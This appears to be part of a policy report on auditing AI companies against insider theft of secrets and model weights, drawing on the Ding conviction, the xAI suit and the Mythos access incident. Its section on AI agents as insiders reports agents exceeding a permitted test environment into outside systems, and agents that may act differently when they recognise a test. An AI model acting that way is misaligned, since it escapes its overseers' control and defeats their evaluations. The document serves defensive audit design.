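An audit of an AI company should be able to catch at least the kinds of theft that insiders at these companies have already committed. In the best-documented case, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, in January 2026 of stealing the company's AI secrets.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. He copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together as a supercomputer. The charges concerned these designs, not model weights. While still at Google, Ding discussed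 a senior job with one Chinese start-up and founded another. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

The jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge upheld the theft convictions but overturned the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports that he was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

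Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Google still took 19 months to discover it, which reflects poorly on its security.

The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) gives the fullest account of how Google found the uploads. Its details are prosecutors' allegations, and the jury didn't have to confirm each one to reach its verdict on the theft. On 2 December 2023, Ding uploaded more files while he was in China, and Google noticed. Six days later he told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his own work. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and didn't mention the 1,000 or more files he had uploaded earlier. He resigned on 26 December. Google suspended his access, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads only after learning,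 around 29 December, that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a chief executive.

The logs already contained evidence of Ding's old uploads. If the investigator had searched them on 8 December instead of accepting his signed statement, Google would probably have found the uploads three weeks sooner. The delay mattered because, according to trial evidence, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, and therefore after he signed the statement.

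Google would have done well in a compliance check. The indictment lists guards, cameras, restricted floors, security training, two-step logins and software that monitored data leaving the network. Google also compared where employees' badges were used with where they logged in. Prosecutors had reason to describe these measures favourably, since the law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. But a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office on three days in December while he was in China. Ding also needed access to the files for his job, so a review of who could read them would have found his access appropriate.

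The indictment doesn't mention any security certificates or earlier audits, so we can't assign the case to a class of audit failure.

### Allegations at other companies

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, alleging that he stole secrets about its Grok models to take to OpenAI and quit three days after selling about $7 million of company shares. xAI says he admitted the theft in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, when it confronted him (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*, 2025).

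No court is known to have ruled on whether Li stole anything. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) was an interim measure. It made Li hand over his devices and accounts, and barred him from working on generative AI at a competitor until xAI had confirmed that its files were gone. Li's lawyer worried that complying might incriminate his client in a possible criminal case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). xAI sued OpenAI separately, and the same judge dismissed that suit in June 2026 without settling whether Li had stolen anything. She ruled that xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI improperly obtained confidential information from Li, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets dismissed*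 (2026).

In a February 2026 case, prosecutors alleged collusion between two sisters who had worked at Google and the husband of one of them, who worked at another technology company. The trade secrets concerned phone processors, not AI models. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, Google detected one sister's file transfers in August 2023 and cut off her access. She then signed a statement that she hadn't shared anything. The couple allegedly spent months photographing confidential documents on computer screens, including that of the husband's work computer.

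All three defendants are presumed innocent. If the allegations are true, Google caught someone taking files on two occasions in 2023 and each time obtained a signed statement that was false. Photographs leave no record of a file transfer, so an auditor who checked only transfer logs would miss them.

In another incident, in April 2026, a handful of people in a private chat group reportedly gained access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company considered too dangerous for general release, on the day it was announced. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, says they got in partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, which evaluated Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity had gone beyond the contractor's systems. The group reportedly used the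 model without attacking anyone, and there is no suggestion that it copied the weights. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, but a security executive interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated that this still gave thousands of people access.

### What the certificates covered

xAI was advertising a SOC 2 Type 2 report on its security controls when it launched Grok 4 in July 2025, the month before it sued Li. Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding* lists the report among the features of the API, the service through which outside developers use the model. xAI's *Security*, a help page for customers, still says the company is compliant, but only customers who sign a confidentiality agreement can look up the details. The public therefore can't tell whether the accountants looked at the research systems Li worked on.

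OpenAI is more open about what its audit covered. It says its SOC 2 report for the first half of 2025 covered the API and three business versions of ChatGPT. A customer can reasonably rely on that report when deciding whether to upload a contract, but it isn't evidence about who can copy the weights of an unreleased model.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of developers that disclose certificates like these. The paper reports little evidence that outside assurance covers company-wide controls or whether a company follows its own safety framework.

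### When the insider is an AI agent

Engineers at AI companies now hand much of their work to agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own using the company's code, files and computers. An agent needs access rights to do this, so it is an insider in the same sense as an employee with a login. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic agents that had permission to use a test environment went beyond it and got into outside organisations' systems. The EU's code of practice had already listed models as a possible insider threat.

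Many controls work against both human and AI insiders. If an account can read only the files it needs, it matters less whether a person or an agent is using it. An agent may know a lot about the company's defences, because it may have helped to write them. An employee can also tell an agent to fetch something, so the company needs to give each agent its own identity. If an agent uses an engineer's login, its actions will appear in the log as hers.

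The comparison with human insiders is weakest for deterrence. Officials in Indonesia stole less when they expected an audit because they could lose elections. An AI agent has no salary or reputation at stake and can't go to prison. A company may be able to train a model to behave as if it cared about being caught, but the studies of village heads and mayors are not evidence that this would work.

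A two-person rule offers less protection when both parties are copies of the same AI model, because they share the same weaknesses, whereas two employees from different departments probably don't. If a misleading document persuades one copy to release a file, it will probably also persuade the copy that is supposed to approve the release. The approver should therefore be a different model or a person.

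AI agents are easier to test than engineers because a company can put an agent through tens of thousands of test tasks. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking a serious rule on each task, independently of the others. A test of 1,000 tasks would miss this about 90 per cent of the time, and the company would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The company would need a test that large because agents that did a million tasks a day would break the rule about 100 times a day. The results are informative only if the agent behaves the same way in real work, and it may not if it recognises that it is being tested.

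Companies can also suspend an AI agent immediately, without a disciplinary hearing or the risk of ruining an innocent person's career, so an auditor can reasonably expect them to act on much weaker evidence against an agent than against an employee.

### Scope and access records

The audit should start from a scope that the company publishes. At Doel, the regulator's published review considered aircraft, explosive gas and hackers, but not a worker opening a valve. An AI company's scope should name the insiders it covers: employees, executives, contractors, suppliers' staff, people who have recently left, and AI agents. It should also name the assets to be protected, such as unreleased weights, training code, chip designs and the systems that monitor agents. The company should list separately anything it leaves out. Publishing the scope would not help a thief much, because it would reveal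 what the auditor examined but not the findings.

At least one scenario should involve two people working together, one of them senior. For example, an engineer requests access to a model's weights, and the manager who approves the request is his accomplice. The auditor then asks what record the pair would leave, and who outside their department would see it. If nobody would see it, the company has the same weakness as Elektrokhimpribor, where the director of production was one of the thieves.

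Next, the auditor should check every access right instead of a sample. Suppose a company has granted 2,000 rights to read sensitive files, and ten are improper because their holders have left or changed jobs. An auditor who picks 25 at random, a common sort of number for a SOC 2 report, has this chance of finding at least one:

1 − C(1990, 25) / C(2000, 25) ≈ 12%

The same formula applies to missing vials in a freezer. The auditor would have to check about 520 of the 2,000 rights to raise the chance to 95 per cent. Checking that many vials would be a lot of work, but software can compare all 2,000 rights with the staff list and the current project lists in minutes.

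The automated check won't be perfect. Suppose it flags eight of the ten improper rights and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 1,990, or about 40. Somebody then has to review 48 cases, which takes perhaps two days. A manager might have approved the two it misses without a good reason, so they look correct in every database. The auditor can find some of these by asking managers to explain a random sample of approvals. She should still use sampling, but for questions like this that need judgement.

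Ding would have passed this check because his access was proper. To catch someone like him, the auditor has to look at how the company responds when data leaves its network. She could review every alert about such transfers from the past year and record how far back investigators searched, how long they took, and whether they relied on the employee's word. At Google in December 2023, she might have found a file containing one alert, a plausible explanation and a signed statement, which would have looked complete to anyone who checked only for paperwork.

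### Tests that staff don't expect

To avoid a leak like the one at Y-12, the auditor should tell only the person playing the thief and one or two senior people about an insider test.

The auditor could create a dummy file that looks valuable and have a volunteer engineer with real access try to send it to a personal account. The important measurement is how long it takes for a person, not just the software, to respond. Another volunteer could ask a colleague to scan his badge while he is away, as Ding's colleague allegedly did for him. A third could hold a phone up to a screen in an open office and see whether anybody asks why.

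The company should publish how many tests it ran and how many it passed, because a "pass" may rest on very few tests. If staff or software caught 18 of 20 attempts, for example, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 68 and 99 per cent. A rate of 68 per cent would be alarming for model weights, because a thief needs to copy them only once.

An audit should test AI agents separately, by giving an agent an opportunity to exceed its permissions and checking whether monitoring detects it if it does. After the incidents of 2026, the auditor should first make sure that the test environment is cut off from the internet, and have someone who didn't design it confirm this.

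### Do warnings reach anyone?

Colleagues noticed something odd about Bruce Ivins and A. Q. Khan, but either told nobody or told people who did nothing. An auditor can test how an AI company would handle such concerns by sending a few realistic reports through each official route. For example, the auditor could report that a contractor has been asking for files unrelated to his work. The contractor would be a volunteer, so that no innocent person came under suspicion. The auditor then times how long the report takes to reach somebody with the power to suspend the contractor's access.

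One of the test reports should be about a senior manager. This test takes almost no effort, and if that manager receives the report, the company has a serious problem.

The auditor should also read every real report from the past year and check what happened to each, because real reports matter more than invented ones. A company with 3,000 staff and no reports in a year is more likely to have a broken reporting system than a workforce with nothing to report. Interviews would help to explain why nobody reported anything. The colleague who scanned Ding's badge told Google that Ding had asked for this while he was travelling. It may have seemed a harmless favour, and training that covers only spies and hackers wouldn't lead anyone to question it.

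### Choosing the auditor and enforcing repairs

The six companies that signed the White House accord could copy Gujarat's reform of pollution audits without waiting for a law. Each would pay into a common fund, and a body that none of them controlled would assign auditors from an approved list, for perhaps three years at a time. A second firm would repeat a randomly chosen fifth of the checks. Access records are well suited to repeat checks because the company can save a copy of them on the day of the audit.

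Companies could fairly object that few firms understand both insider threats and AI research, and that an auditor assigned to OpenAI this year might have worked at Google last year. Until more firms qualify, the board committee could choose the auditor and publish the fee, along with any other money the auditor earns from the company. This arrangement is weaker because the company still pays, but managers would not choose who examines their work.

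Every serious finding needs a deadline so that it doesn't go unfixed, as Y-12's broken camera did. An AI company might allow one day to remove a former employee's access to model weights and 30 days to repair a gap in monitoring. Any temporary measure should expire on a fixed date. If the company misses a deadline, it should lose something it values, such as the use of the affected system, until the auditor repeats the test and the system passes.

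Someone outside the company has to be able to insist that it fix serious weaknesses. The auditor's contract should allow, and preferably require, her to tell a public authority about any that the company has left unrepaired. In the United States it isn't obvious which authority that would be, because no federal agency regulates security at AI companies the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at reactors. If the auditor reports only to the board, repairs depend on directors who may be reluctant to delay a profitable model.

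### What such an audit could make worse

Auditors who can examine everything become insiders themselves. In the Mythos incident, for example, the contractor whose employee reportedly let the group in was working as an evaluator. An auditor who serves several companies would be an especially valuable target for a foreign intelligence service because she would know each company's weak points.

Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that giving auditors technical information makes their conclusions more reliable but the company less secure. They suggest limiting access by tier and time, or having auditors work in a "clean room", a controlled space for examining sensitive material. Most of the tests above need only limited access. Auditors need to see who can read the weights and what happens when someone tries to copy a dummy file, but not the weights themselves. The company should screen auditors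 and log their activity as it does for its own staff, and the published scope of the audit should list them among the insiders.

The company can split the audit report to make it less useful to a thief, so that the people who repair the badge system don't read about gaps in the file monitoring. It could publish the audit's scope, the number of tests and the number of overdue repairs, and keep the details of each weakness secret until it is fixed.

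The harm to whistleblowers is harder to limit. Suppose an engineer believes that managers have hidden a dangerous test result, and she copies the report to show a regulator. Monitoring software would flag her for the same reason as Ding. Managers could then use the insider threat programme to find out who had complained, and her colleagues would learn to keep quiet. The company could end up less safe than before, because it would lose their tips about real thieves.

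A company can give some protection to staff who report concerns. They should be able to reach the board committee or a regulator by a route that the security team can't monitor. The company should also log every search that investigators make of an employee's activity. An auditor can then check whether people who reported a concern were more likely than other staff to have their files searched in the following weeks. If they were, the company would need to give a good reason for those searches.

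### Who should oversee it?

Mitch and colleagues set out four ways of overseeing security at AI developers. The ratings in the last column are their judgements, not measurements.

| Approach | Who checks | After a failure | Security achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | A new institute in the Commerce Department | Penalties, suspension of operations, public disclosure | High |
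| Authorisation to sell to federal agencies | An outside assessor | Loss of authorisation | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | An outside assessor, then a committee | Loss of the certificate, public disclosure | Medium to low |
| Self-regulation with government help | The company | Nothing fixed | Low |

The first approach would require an act of Congress. It would cover every developer of high-risk models, and its outline includes attempted break-ins by government testers and protection for whistleblowers. It would also cost companies the most, and Mitch and colleagues warn that strict rules could slow innovation and keep small firms out. The law could also lapse, as the security rules for chemical plants did in 2023.

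Federal purchasing rules would be easier to introduce because they could build on the existing system for approving cloud services. But they would apply only to companies that want government business. They might also cover only the products the government buys, and a company's most dangerous model may be one it hasn't released. SOC 2 reports on business products have the same problem.

An industry body could start soonest and would know the technology best, but companies could leave if the standards became demanding. Both this approach and the purchasing rules rely on regular vulnerability scans, which look for flaws in software. A scan would not have revealed an engineer who was using his own login to read files he was allowed to read. The periodic audits would have to cover insiders, which Mitch and colleagues' outline allows but does not guarantee.

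The fourth approach would still give developers more access to government break-in tests and to government programmes for vetting staff, which can check for things that no private employer can look up. Chemical companies missed this vetting most when their programme ended.

Gomez and colleagues propose an internal audit team that reports directly to the board, which could work under any of the four. Listed companies and banks already have such teams. The researchers divide the team's work into three levels: the model's behaviour, the systems around it (such as access controls and logs), and the way the company makes decisions. Most outside assurance today is about the model's behaviour, which they point out offers no protection against the theft of weights. The results of auditing the surrounding systems also stay valid for longer, and these audits are cheaper because ordinary security auditors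 have most of the necessary skills.

Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers release a major model about every 110 days, so an annual audit would be about three releases out of date by the time of the next one. A permanent internal team could work all year, checking access rights every night and running a surprise test every month. It would also expose fewer secrets to outsiders.

An internal audit team may struggle to be independent, because the company pays its members and they may also own its shares. Schuett, in an earlier analysis that Gomez and colleagues discuss, doubts whether auditors can stay independent in a fast-moving company that its founder still runs. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining a permanent head of audit inside the company with specialists from outside. The specialists would add expertise, but they would still be working for the company,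 so their checks would still be first-party.

The accord already requires each company to set up an internal team by 31 December 2026, and does not prevent that team from examining staff as well as models. The team could start with the full check of access rights, which requires no new law and costs little. The external auditor could then repeat a randomly chosen part of the team's work and, without telling the team, try to get a dummy file out of the building.
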